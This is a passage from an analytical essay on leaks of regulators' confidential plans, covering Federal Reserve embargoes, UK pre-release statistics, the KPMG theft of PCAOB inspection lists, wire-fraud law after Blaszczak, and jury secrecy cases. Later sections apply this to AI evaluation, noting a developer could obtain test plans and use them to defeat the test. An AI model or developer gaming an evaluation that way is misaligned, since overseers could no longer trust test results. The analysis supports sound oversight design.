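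After the accidental email of April 2013, Federal Reserve OIG's *Board Should Strengthen Controls* (2013) called for tighter handling of the minutes. The Fed also controls how its announcements reach the press. In 2014 and 2015, according to an audit by Federal Reserve OIG (2016), news organisations received sensitive information under embargo, either in a locked room at the Board or through a special computer application. Such controls reduce the number of ways an official document can get out too early, but they do not address Lacker's call or Rogers's alleged meetings.

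Journalists in a locked room can also leak information. Mihm cites research from Singapore Management University that found signs of leaks in trading data from just before the Fed's announcements, when reporters already had the news. The Fed can reduce the risk of leaks by publishing information sooner. In 1927, after rumours of leaks, it began publishing figures on loans to brokers in New York and Chicago on Thursday instead of the following Monday. The figures were ready by the close of business on Wednesday, so the change cut the time in which they could leak from about five days to one.

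### Early access to British statistics

The Fed's rules are sensible responses to known leaks, but it is hard to tell how many leaks they prevent. A safeguard is easier to test with British official statistics, because one rule changed on a known date and we may be able to tell from prices whether traders had the figures early.

Ministers and officials used to receive many statistics before the public did. In 2016, the Department for Work and Pensions was reprimanded for sharing employment figures with up to 300 people before their release, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end*. If each of 300 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% per release.

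PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* describes an analysis, reported by The Wall Street Journal, of 207 economic releases between April 2011 and December 2016. In 172 of them, the figure differed from analysts' consensus forecast. Markets had moved in the direction of the surprise before publication in 59.7% of those cases. By chance, this would happen about half the time, and so large a departure from half would occur only about 1% of the time.

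That pattern is suspicious, but some investors may simply forecast better than the analysts whose predictions make up the consensus. They might count lorries or buy data on card payments, then trade on a good estimate before the release. Evidence from before the ban can't distinguish skilful forecasting from leaks.

John Pullinger, the UK's National Statistician, first reduced the number of people with early access to statistics and the time they had. He then ended all early access to statistics produced by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), effective 1 July 2017. In a letter to the head of the UK Statistics Authority (Pullinger, 2017, *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS*), he cited a trend towards more early access and the damage this did to trust.

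If the early price movements stopped when the ban began, skilful forecasting would be a poor explanation for them, because investors are unlikely to have all become worse at forecasting that summer. The change would suggest that much of the information had come from people on the early-access lists. The statisticians would be a less likely source, because they still had the figures after the ban. The change would not reveal who leaked the information or whether they did so deliberately. The 2011–2016 data end six months before the ban, so they can't show whether it worked.

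A comparison over a short period could easily mislead. At about 30 surprises a year, the two years after the ban would provide only 60. If markets moved the right way in 50% of them, compared with 59.7% before the ban, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Researchers would learn more from the size and timing of the price movements than from counting how often prices moved the right way. They would also have to allow for the publicity about suspicious trading, which might have deterred informants, and for Pullinger's earlier restrictions, which might have reduced leaks before July 2017.

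Statistics that officials could still see early could serve as a comparison group. HM Treasury (2019) still allowed access to its own statistics up to 24 hours before publication, although its ministers and officials had lost early access to the monthly public finance figures for which the ONS was responsible. If price movements disappeared before ONS releases but continued before comparable releases with early access, the ban would be the most likely cause. Comparable releases would be hard to find, because traders care much more about inflation and employment than about most departmental statistics.

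The ban also has exceptions, and the ONS publishes its correspondence about them, including letters from March 2024 about giving the Bank of England early access to inflation and labour market figures. If prices moved early again only before releases covered by such an exception, that would be further evidence that early access causes leaks. If prices did not move early before those releases, that might be because sharing figures with a few named people is much safer than sharing them with 300.

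## The KPMG audit case and the law on regulators' leaks

In the KPMG case, the leak went to the firm that the regulator was about to inspect, and the firm used it to change what the inspectors would find. The known leaks from the Federal Reserve went instead to investors or, allegedly, to a foreign government. The KPMG case is unusually well documented because KPMG admitted the facts when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

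KPMG is one of the Big Four audit firms, which check the accounts of most large listed companies. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Each year it inspects a sample of each large firm's audits. Its inspectors read the workpapers, the file of tests and calculations behind an audit report, and look for deficiencies. The PCAOB tells a firm which audits it has chosen only shortly before inspecting them, so that the firm can't do extra work or alter the file.

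In September 2014, the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits in its 2013 inspections had deficiencies, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The SEC's chief accountant was highly critical, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority.

### From the regulator to the firm

KPMG responded in part by hiring Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year, the areas it would focus on in each, and its criteria for choosing which audits to inspect.

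On his first day at KPMG, Sweet had lunch with his new colleagues. He later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank, and that he indicated it would. By his account, Middendorf told him the next day to share such information fully and to remember who paid him. Within days, Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw PCAOB inspections of the firm, had the whole list. The PCAOB had officially told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on it.

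By the time KPMG got the 2015 list, it had locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits and could do little with the files, so it used the list to prepare people instead. Sweet told some of the partners in charge of the listed audits why the PCAOB had picked those audits, so that they could tailor their answers to the inspectors. KPMG's training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer", and its head office believed that good answers made inspectors much less likely to find a deficiency.

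Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder* (2018), an order that sets out allegations, he told a colleague that four clients had only a remote chance of inspection. A firm could use such a tip to decide where to do less work, though the order doesn't say that KPMG did. Sweet also sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on a competitor's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win another Spanish bank as a client.

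Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still an inspector at the PCAOB. Sweet lobbied KPMG to hire her. Eight days after he started at the firm, he asked her for a confidential document, which she sent the same day. In June she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection of a KPMG client. KPMG hired her that August.

The two official accounts of Holder's last months at the PCAOB differ. According to the SEC's 2018 order, she told the PCAOB's ethics staff in late May that she had withdrawn from all work on KPMG. Prosecutors said in *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that she kept working on KPMG inspections while she was seeking a job at the firm. Her first leak came before the date she gave for withdrawing, and the second came after it.

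With Holder gone, KPMG needed a new informant inside the PCAOB, and Jeffrey Wada became one. Wada had once inspected KPMG but now worked on another firm. In March 2016, he learned that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion and told a colleague that it had "screwed" him. He then opened the list of KPMG inspections in an internal database, phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients. (The SEC's earlier order says 12.)

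Wada seems to have acted out of anger in 2016, but by 2017 he also wanted a job. That January he gave Holder a preliminary list of the year's inspections. The SEC alleged that he sent her his résumé the day after she passed on the names, writing that he was trying to sell himself to KPMG. In February he texted her that he had "the grocery list" and then read her 47 stock ticker symbols, one for each client on what she believed was the final list.

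### Seven banks and a 45-day window

When Wada called in March 2016, KPMG had already issued its audit reports on the 13 clients. Auditing standards required it to finish all testing before issuing a report, but then allowed up to 45 days to assemble the final file. The audits on Wada's list were within that period, so KPMG's staff could still edit the workpapers.

Seven of the clients were banks in a KPMG monitoring programme on loan loss allowances, the money a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The PCAOB had often criticised KPMG's work in this area, and the firm had presented the programme to its regulators as proof that it was taking the criticism seriously. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, agreed that Sweet should lead a new review of the seven files.

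Britt hid the purpose by telling the partners in charge of all 35 banks in the programme that his department was collecting information for a routine wrap-up. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others suggested revisions to the seven files, and the audit teams decided which to accept. According to prosecutors, the revisions sometimes involved finding deficiencies or doing audit work that nobody had done before the report came out. KPMG said in a 2017 statement that the affair did not affect any of its audit opinions or its clients' financial statements.

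The counter-move worked. In 2016 the PCAOB initially had no comments on KPMG's audits of general loan loss allowances, which it had regularly criticised in earlier years. It classed two of the seven bank audits as "positive quality events", meaning they were so good that it wanted to find out why. Its conclusions could have led it to recommend KPMG's monitoring programme to other firms.

After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace those KPMG had known about, and found deficiencies in the audit of loan loss allowances at six. If each of the original seven audits had a 60% chance of the same kind of deficiency, the chance of finding none in all seven would have been about 1 in 600. The comparison is imperfect because the replacement audits may have been worse to begin with, and inspectors who knew about the scheme may have looked harder. But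 these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

The leak's effect on KPMG's overall score is harder to measure. The PCAOB held back its 2016 report until January 2019, when, as Whitehouse (2019) reported, it described high levels of deficiencies. Going Concern, an accounting news site, gives these deficiency rates for KPMG:

| Inspection year | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
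|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with deficiencies | 34% | 46% | 54% | 38% | 43% | 50% | 37% |

The 43% rate for 2016 doesn't show the leak's effect, because the PCAOB published it after discovering the scheme and inspecting the replacement banks. The fall in the rate in 2015, the year of Sweet's list, may be partly due to better-prepared answers. However, the rate was about as low in 2018, after everyone involved had left, so KPMG could evidently reach that level without a leak.

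KPMG's success with the leaked list also gave the firm a reason to seek the next one. Whittle worried that if KPMG couldn't get the list again for the next round, the deficiencies would return and the firm would find it hard to explain why.

### How colleagues exposed the scheme

The February 2017 list was more useful than the earlier ones because the audits on it were still in progress, so KPMG could improve the work itself before issuing its reports. Wada also passed on the inspectors' focus areas for the banks and the PCAOB's list of KPMG partners with poor evaluations. When Sweet asked what to do with the information, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use".

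Investors in the 47 companies might even have benefited, since KPMG would have taken more care over their audits. But specialists KPMG moved to these audits could not help with those of its many other clients. The PCAOB would have judged the whole firm by the audits that had received extra help.

Whittle told Sweet to warn some of the partners discreetly. Sweet's warning led one of them to suspect that the firm had confidential PCAOB information. Her concerns reached KPMG's lawyers, and the firm reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation. According to prosecutors, Holder then deleted messages and talked of buying a "burner phone", while Sweet burned evidence and gave KPMG's lawyers a falsified copy of the list. The SEC alleged that Holder and Sweet had agreed to say that the ticker symbols had arrived in the post with no return address.

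KPMG could have stopped the scheme a year earlier. In early 2016, a subordinate told Scott Marcello, the firm's vice chair of audit, that staff had obtained confidential information from inside the PCAOB. The PCAOB (2022) found that he failed to act and fined him $100,000 for poor supervision, the first time it had punished anyone for that. Marcello neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Worryingly, the discovery depended on one partner's suspicion. Neither SEC order mentions any sign that the PCAOB had noticed the leak on its own, although an employee had opened the KPMG list with no reason to read it and KPMG's results had suddenly improved. If Sweet had phrased his warning more carefully, or if the partner had kept quiet, the 2016 results would probably have stood.

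KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that the penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, so it isn't possible to say how much of it was for the leak. Auditors had shared answers, and until November 2015 some had also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web link. A few passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.

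### What made the scheme work

Recruiting from the PCAOB gave KPMG both confidential information and people who could get more of it. Sweet knew what was worth taking, and he and Holder still had friends at the PCAOB after they left. After offering Sweet a job, Whittle allegedly asked him which other PCAOB employees the firm should recruit. An inspector who hopes to join the firm she inspects has a reason to please it, even if nobody asks her for anything. The PCAOB's ethics rules forbade staff to disclose confidential information, even after they left, and those rules applied to Sweet, Holder and Wada.

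The PCAOB also chose many of its inspections well in advance, which left time for the names to leak. By early February 2017, Wada could read out what appeared to be the list for the whole year. If the PCAOB had drawn the 47 names in four batches during the year, one leaked batch would have exposed about 12 audits, and Wada would have had to take the same risk four times to expose them all. Late selection gives inspectors less time to arrange travel and find specialists in the right industries. It also wouldn't stop a firm from repairing a file after the official notice arrives.

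KPMG could easily repair its workpapers after issuing a report because the files stayed open. It later began locking its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, although auditing standards still allowed 45 days. Under that rule, Wada's call in March 2016 would have come too late for any report that KPMG had issued more than a few days earlier. In the ten-duty example, a quick lock makes late repair harder, which raises the leak threshold. It would not have helped in 2017, when the audits were still under way.

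KPMG wanted to improve a score that came from a small sample. Suppose the PCAOB inspects 50 audits, and seven of them each have a 60% chance of a deficiency. Repairing those seven files would remove about four deficiencies and lower the rate by about eight percentage points, for example from 46% to 38%. KPMG could have achieved the same drop honestly only by improving audits across the firm, because it would not have known which audits the PCAOB would pick.

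The people responsible for improving KPMG's inspection results were also in charge of fixing the problems in its audits. In January 2019, the PCAOB published previously private criticisms from two earlier inspection reports because KPMG had failed to address them, according to NASBA's *PCAOB Makes KPMG Criticisms Public*. In a response quoted by the International Accounting Bulletin, KPMG said that people who were misusing PCAOB information had led its efforts for much of the period. Being able to use that information to raise the inspection results gave them less reason to improve the audits.

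### What the PCAOB changed afterwards

The PCAOB tightened its internal data security, set up an ethics tip line for its staff and created an office to manage risks across the organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice and added independent directors to its board.

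Better data security could have stopped Sweet from copying files on his way out, or Wada from opening a list he didn't need for his work. In 2016, the database only displayed a warning that misuse could lead to penalties. But even strict access controls would leave the list open to the people inspecting KPMG that year, whom the firm would most like to hire. A tip line helps only if a colleague notices something. Wada complained to a colleague about his promotion, but there is no indication that anyone at the PCAOB knew about his calls to Holder.

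None of these measures slows the movement of staff from the PCAOB to the firms. A waiting period before inspectors could join a firm they had inspected would make such jobs less tempting as a reward, but the PCAOB would find it harder to recruit experienced auditors, who often expect to return to the industry.

The PCAOB may now rely more on the firms it inspects. In April 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to the right audits and let them inspect more of them. But a firm that ranks its own clients by risk can guess, without any leak, which audits the PCAOB will choose, and may be tempted to rank them with that in mind.

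The latest inspection results show why the PCAOB needs to keep secret which audits it will inspect. Its August 2026 reports on the Big Four showed improvements that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls astonishing. Better audits or more lenient inspections could explain them, and nothing suggests that anyone leaked the lists this time. The PCAOB could test for a leak as it did in 2017, by inspecting some extra audits that it had never put on a list.

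### Whether a regulator's plans are property

Prosecutors charged the KPMG defendants mainly with wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The trial judge accepted that the inspection lists could be property because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them. In March 2019, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud. Their convictions were later thrown out because of a case about a different kind of leak.

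Christopher Worrall worked at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that decides how much the government's health programmes pay for treatments. Between 2009 and 2014, he told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who had become a consultant, about unannounced payment changes. Blaszczak passed this information to hedge fund clients, including partners at Deerfield, which bet against the shares of companies that payment cuts would hurt. In 2018 a jury acquitted the four defendants of the traditional form of insider trading but convicted them of wire fraud and of converting government property to their own use. It also convicted three of them of a separate securities fraud offence.

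An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2019. The next year, the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States*, which concerned New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a mayor. The officials had abused their power, but the court held that they had not committed property fraud, because deciding who may use a lane is a regulatory choice and they had not aimed to take the lanes or public employees' time. The Supreme Court then sent the CMS case back, and the government conceded that the property charges in that case could not stand.

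In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), two of the three judges agreed that leaking CMS's plans didn't take property from the government. A business such as a newspaper can own confidential information because it gathers the information to sell, but CMS doesn't sell its plans, and a leak costs the government no money directly. After a leak, the agency can also still change the payment rate, drop it or announce it on another day. The majority reasoned that if changing a regulator's decision, as in *Kelly*, doesn't take property from the government, then learning the decision early doesn't either.

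Judge Sullivan, dissenting, thought that the last step confused interfering with the government as a regulator, by changing its rules, with interfering with it as an owner, by taking its confidential records. The hedge funds didn't want to change the payment rates, and their trades depended on the rates staying the same. Sullivan also argued that property needn't have a market value, and gave the example of a family's old baby shoes. It made little sense to him that fraud law would protect a manufacturer's secret figures on what a medical device costs to make but not the government's secret figures on what it will pay for the same device.

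He seems right that taking information and changing a decision are different wrongs, so the conclusion doesn't follow from *Kelly* as easily as the majority suggests. But under a broad rule that made every unannounced plan government property, an official who described one to a reporter might be committing a serious crime, even if the public had good reason to know about it.

The two sides also disagreed about an older case, *United States v. Girard*, in which a drug dealer tried to buy the names of informants from Drug Enforcement Administration records. The same appeal court had held in 1979 that this information was a "thing of value" to the government. The majority in *Blaszczak* kept that ruling because the targets of an investigation could use such names to hide drugs or escape arrest. Sullivan replied that leaked payment rates also hampered the work of the agency that set them, by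 encouraging one-sided lobbying and forcing it to restrict what information its staff shared with each other.

A list of planned inspections is arguably more like the informants' names than the payment rates. The hedge funds traded on the leaked rates without interfering with the agency's decision, but KPMG used the PCAOB's list to hide what the inspectors were looking for. Prosecutors could have argued that the *Girard* reasoning covered the KPMG case, but this would have been somewhat difficult because *Girard* interpreted a law on government property and the KPMG defendants faced wire fraud charges.

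In July 2023, prosecutors asked the Second Circuit for permission to drop the charges. In a statement filed with the court's *Motion Information Statement* form, they conceded that the PCAOB's lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power, and said the trial evidence had not sufficiently distinguished the lists from the payment plans in *Blaszczak*. Middendorf and Wada consented, so no party opposed the request. The court granted it on 5 December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

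### What became of the defendants

By March 2024, none of the six people charged in the KPMG case had a conviction. The trial court set aside the convictions of Sweet, Whittle, Britt and Holder, who had pleaded guilty. In Britt's case, the court said prosecutors had offered no proof of one element of the crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024).

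By the time of the reversals, Holder had already served eight months in prison, and the United States had deported Britt to Australia because of his guilty plea. He was still there in March 2024. The judge had sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both were free on bail during their appeals.

Fraud law left prosecutors one other charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States or one of its agencies. This offence doesn't have to involve property, and it can cover people who use deceit to obstruct an agency's work. In *Blaszczak*, the Second Circuit left open a retrial on this charge, but prosecutors agreed to drop it in July 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Drop Charges Against Three in Government Insider Case* (2023).

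The law allowed prosecutors in the KPMG case to charge Middendorf and Wada with conspiring to defraud the SEC, which uses the PCAOB's inspection reports, but the jury acquitted them of that charge. That left only their wire fraud convictions, which were later thrown out. Holder had pleaded guilty to the same conspiracy charge. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that *Blaszczak* didn't affect that conviction, but the judge set it aside too because he thought it unfair to leave her worse off than colleagues who had gone to trial.

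The jury acquitted John Rogers of conspiracy, but that doesn't settle whether a central bank's secrets are property either, since the charge came under a different law.

*Blaszczak* binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but the Justice Department's prosecutors everywhere are subject to its view that government information must typically have economic value to the agency to count as property. In a related case, the Department dropped its appeal against the acquittal of a woman who had taken a banking regulator's plans for winding up four banks in a crisis. An American official who gave an AI developer a government test plan might therefore not be guilty of property fraud, even if the developer used the plan to defeat the test.

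Private evaluators' information, such as METR's, could more easily count as property, but they too may have to show that it has commercial value. In July 2025, the same appeal court held that a company's confidential information is property for this purpose only if it has such value to the company, according to Duane Morris' *Second Circuit Narrows the Scope of Wire Fraud Statute* (2025). An evaluator that charges developers for its tests could point to the fees it would lose if the questions leaked. A nonprofit that tests models for free might find it harder to show commercial value.

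### Penalties that do not depend on fraud law

KPMG's $50 million penalty stood after the criminal case collapsed because it was based on a PCAOB rule that requires audit firms to act with integrity. The SEC didn't have to prove that the lists were property. The fine against Marcello didn't require that proof either, because it was based on his failure to supervise. The PCAOB's own ethics code forbids staff to disclose any non-public information from their work, regardless of its value or owner.

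Bloomberg Government reported that all six defendants were also barred from practising before the SEC as accountants, and that most lost or gave up their accounting licences. But the SEC later dropped its administrative case against Middendorf and Wada, along with about 40 unrelated cases, because of a problem with access to its own servers.

Goldman Sachs paid two penalties after a similar leak from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Goldman hired one of the New York Fed's examiners in 2014. He then obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague who still worked there, and shared some of the material at Goldman, which was advising a bank he had helped to supervise. Goldman agreed in 2015 to pay $50 million to New York State's financial regulator, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve Board fined it $36.3 million for using and disclosing confidential supervisory information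 without permission.

Bank regulators imposed both penalties under their own powers, which didn't depend on whether the documents were property. The criminal case against the examiner and his former colleague did depend on that, because they pleaded guilty to a minor charge of stealing government property. The appeal court read the same law narrowly in *Blaszczak* seven years later, so prosecutors might struggle to bring that charge in New York today, but the regulators could still fine the bank.

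Regulators could punish KPMG and Goldman in this way because both firms need their approval to do business. The American government's testing body for AI cannot block a release. If a developer obtained its test plans, it could do little more than stop sharing information with that developer or end their agreement.

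## Secrecy and leaks in jury deliberations

A jury is a group of citizens, usually twelve, who hear the evidence in a trial, discuss it in private and decide the outcome. In England, anyone who deliberately discloses what jurors said, argued or voted during their deliberations commits an offence, and so does anyone who asks for that information. The offence doesn't depend on whether the information counts as property. In the KPMG case, by contrast, American courts overturned the fraud convictions because they would not treat a regulator's plans as property.

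### What a party could do with the jury's leanings

Suppose a woman is suing a company for $10 million, and both sides think she has a 50% chance of winning. During deliberations, a juror tells her lawyer that most of the other jurors are against her, and he lowers his estimate to 10%. Her claim is now worth about $1 million, but the company doesn't know this and would still pay up to $5 million to end the case. If she settles for $3 million, she gets $2 million more than she could expect from a verdict.

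A criminal defendant who learns that the jury is about to convict has a reason to look for an irregularity that would make the judge stop the trial, because a new jury might be more sympathetic. The defendant could also approach a wavering juror. Where the verdict must be unanimous, one stubborn juror can prevent a conviction.

Parties can react in some of these ways without a leak. Jurors who have a question send the judge a note, which both sides usually see. The parties can lawfully read the note for clues and settle before the verdict.

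### A note about money

*Ford Motor Company v. Ezequiel Castillo*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2014, shows how much a jury note can be worth. The passengers of a Ford Explorer that rolled over sued Ford, alleging two design defects. By the end of the first full day of deliberations, the jury had unanimously cleared Ford of one. Eight jurors favoured Ford on the other, two were undecided, and two, including the foreperson, were against Ford.

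The next day, the foreperson didn't come to court, and the judge said she had been in hospital all night with a sick child. During the break, the passengers' lawyer, Mark Cantu, called Ford. For months he had refused less than $15 million, but by the evening he was asking for $1.96 million and Ford was offering $1.5 million. Ford's negotiator recalled Cantu saying several times that his price would rise to $3 million if the jury sent a note about damages.

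The following morning, the judge received a note that asked, "What is the maximum amount that can be awarded?" Jurors would need to know this only if they had decided against Ford, so Ford immediately agreed to pay $3 million. The passengers were claiming $35 million. If we ignore legal costs and assume Ford expected to pay the full claim if it lost, a $1.5 million settlement was fair at a 4% chance of losing, and a $3 million settlement was fair at 9%. The note therefore only had to raise Ford's estimate of its chance of losing by about five percentage points to justify the larger settlement.

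Ford's lawyers then spoke to the other eleven jurors and learned that the jury had not been discussing damages. The foreperson had sent the note herself, although several jurors had told her not to. Ford refused to pay, and a second jury found the settlement invalid, partly because of fraud.

The Supreme Court of Texas held that the second jury could reasonably infer that Cantu and the foreperson had colluded. The foreperson denied speaking to any lawyers during the trial, and Cantu denied predicting the note. The evidence was circumstantial, but the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2015) left the judgment for Ford in place.

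If the second jury was right, the note was a false signal sent through a lawful channel. Ford knew it might be misreading the jury, but it had little reason to suspect that the note didn't come from the jury. An oversight body's official questions to a company could mislead it in the same way if one member could send them without the others' approval.

### A Facebook conversation in Manchester

The High Court of Justice's *Attorney General v Fraill & Anor* (2011) describes a leak that the juror admitted. In the summer of 2010, Joanne Fraill was a juror in a long drugs trial in Manchester. The jury acquitted one defendant, Jamie Sewart, while still considering charges against others. Fraill then contacted Sewart on Facebook, and they exchanged messages for about half an hour.

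Sewart asked what was happening with one of the remaining charges, and Fraill replied that no one was "budging". She begged Sewart to keep quiet because the judge might declare a mistrial. She seemed surprised that nobody had caught her nodding, blinking and making hand signals, presumably in court.

Sewart said she had deleted the messages, but the next morning she told her solicitor about them, and the judge found out. He questioned the jurors one at a time. The first seven denied any contact with a defendant, but Fraill, the eighth, admitted it at once. The judge discharged the jury. At a new trial on the unresolved charges, one defendant was convicted and two were acquitted.

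The High Court sentenced Fraill to eight months in prison for contempt of court, for both the leak and her internet research about the defendants. Sewart, who received the leaked information, was given a two-month suspended sentence. The court found that she had made no significant attempt to influence Fraill. The Next Web's *Landmark Facebook case sees juror and defendant guilty of contempt of court* (2011) put the cost of the trial's collapse at £6 million. That figure may include two earlier attempts at the trial, which had failed before Fraill became a juror.

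Knowing that the jury was stuck would have helped the remaining defendants. A defendant who was considering pleading guilty to a lesser charge, for example, could have decided to wait. The leak could also have helped them even if they did nothing, because it ended a trial that might have convicted them.

### A bag of cash for Juror 52

In April 2024, seven people went on trial in Minnesota, accused of stealing about $47 million from government programmes to feed children. The case was part of a larger fraud investigation named after the nonprofit Feeding Our Future. During the trial, two defendants looked up a juror's home address and family online, according to the IRS's *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025). They recruited Ladan Ali to offer the juror a bribe.

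Ali told them that she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000 for an acquittal. She had never spoken to the juror. MPR News' *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot* (2026) reports that the men raised $200,000 and Ali kept $80,000 of it. On a Sunday evening between two days of closing arguments, she took the remaining $120,000 to the juror's house in a gift bag. She gave it to a relative of the juror and promised more if the juror voted to acquit, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota's *First Defendant Sentenced for Scheme to Bribe Feeding Our Future Juror*.

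The juror, known in court as Juror 52, called the police. The next morning, Judge Nancy Brasel dismissed her and, without explaining why, asked the other jurors individually whether anyone had contacted them over the weekend. One of them said in MPR News' *Feeding Our Future juror describes deliberations, bribery shock* (2026) that they learned of the bribe only after their verdict. The jury convicted five of the seven defendants.

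Brasel's silence protected the defendants as well as the trial. The jury acquitted Said Farah, who had helped to raise the bribe money, because it thought the prosecution hadn't proved its case against him. It might have been less careful if it had known about the gift bag. Farah later pleaded guilty to his part in the bribery and received six and a half years in prison.

The other four people in the plot also pleaded guilty and received sentences of four to ten years. The longest went to Farah's brother Abdiaziz, who reset his phone to destroy evidence after the court ordered him to hand it over, according to the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months' imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026).

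The bribers chose their target before deliberations had started, so no deliberations had leaked and they didn't know how any juror would vote. Ali had made up the only inside information they had. With a real informant in the jury room, they could have waited to learn which juror was undecided.

### Keeping outsiders and jurors apart

Judges order jurors not to discuss the case with outsiders. This stops jurors from revealing the jury's views and outsiders from influencing them. Unlike the Fed's blackout periods, the ban covers the whole trial. It works only if jurors obey it, and Fraill broke it despite hearing the judge's instructions repeatedly. English judges can also make jurors hand over their phones for a time.

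*Sequestration* means keeping the jurors together, often in a hotel, away from the public and the news. Brasel sequestered the jury during its deliberations so that it wouldn't hear about the bribe, according to Sahan Journal. Sequestration would also have made a second approach to a juror much harder. But it is impractical to keep jurors in a hotel for a trial of several months, and Ali delivered the bribe while they were still going home each night.

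In an *anonymous jury*, the court withholds the jurors' names from the public, and sometimes from the parties, to stop people from finding jurors and threatening or bribing them. The public knew Juror 52 only by her number, but the defendants evidently knew who she was. Investigators photographed slips of paper with jurors' names, hidden in a water bottle. Withholding the names from the defendants would have made their online research harder. But the defendants also gave Ali a photograph of the juror's car and a map of the garage where she parked, and Ali could have followed the car without knowing the driver's name.

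Anonymity makes it harder for defence lawyers to spot possible bias among jurors. If the court hides jurors' names, they may also conclude that the defendant is dangerous. Nor does anonymity stop a juror from making the first contact, as Fraill did.

*Alternates* are spare jurors who hear all the evidence and can replace someone who has to leave. Their main purpose is to keep a trial going when a juror falls ill, but they also make tampering less rewarding. If a judge had to start again whenever somebody offered a juror money, a defendant who expected to lose could get a new trial by offering a bribe that was likely to be discovered.

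English law adds criminal penalties through four offences in the Juries Act 1974, which apply to juries sworn since April 2015. They cover researching a case, sharing that research with other jurors, showing an intention to decide on something other than the evidence, and disclosing deliberations. Each carries up to two years in prison (Crown Prosecution Service, *Juror Misconduct Offences*, 2022), and the ban on disclosure never expires. If a similar law had protected the American audit regulator's inspection lists, prosecutors could have charged both Wada and the people at KPMG without proving that anybody owned the lists.

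The High Court said in Fraill's case that this secrecy lets jurors speak more frankly, because they know that nobody outside the room will find out who held an unpopular view. Fehrler and Hahn's experiment supports this reasoning, since the experts in it shared less information when a colleague could leak.

When someone improperly contacts a juror, the court has to decide whether the verdict can stand. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a U.S. Supreme Court case, an unnamed person told a juror in a tax trial that the juror could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favour. The juror reported this to the judge, who told the prosecutors but not the defence. The FBI investigated, and the judge and prosecutors apparently decided that the remark had been a joke. Remmer, the defendant, learned about this from the newspapers after the jury had convicted him.

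In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about a pending case is presumptively prejudicial. The government must then show, at a hearing that includes the defendant, that the contact was harmless. This puts the burden of proof on the side better able to investigate. Without the presumption, Remmer would have had to prove how the contact affected the juror's thinking. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how strong the presumption still is.

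The investigation in *Remmer* may have done more harm than the remark. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1956, the Court noted that the juror knew the FBI was looking into the incident but didn't learn the result during the trial. He might have worried that an acquittal would look as if he had taken a bribe. In *Gold v. United States* (1957), the Court ordered a new trial because of an official intrusion into a jury's privacy, even though the intrusion was unintentional. Brasel's brief questions to each juror were a gentler way to find out whether the problem had spread.

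### What a closed room can hide

Secrecy also protects jurors who behave badly. In 1785, the English judge Lord Mansfield refused to hear jurors' testimony that they had decided a case by a game of chance. American courts adopted his approach, and Congress wrote a version of it into rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. When somebody challenges a verdict, the rule stops jurors from testifying about what they said or did during deliberations. They may still testify that outside information or influence reached the jury, or that somebody filled in the verdict form wrongly.

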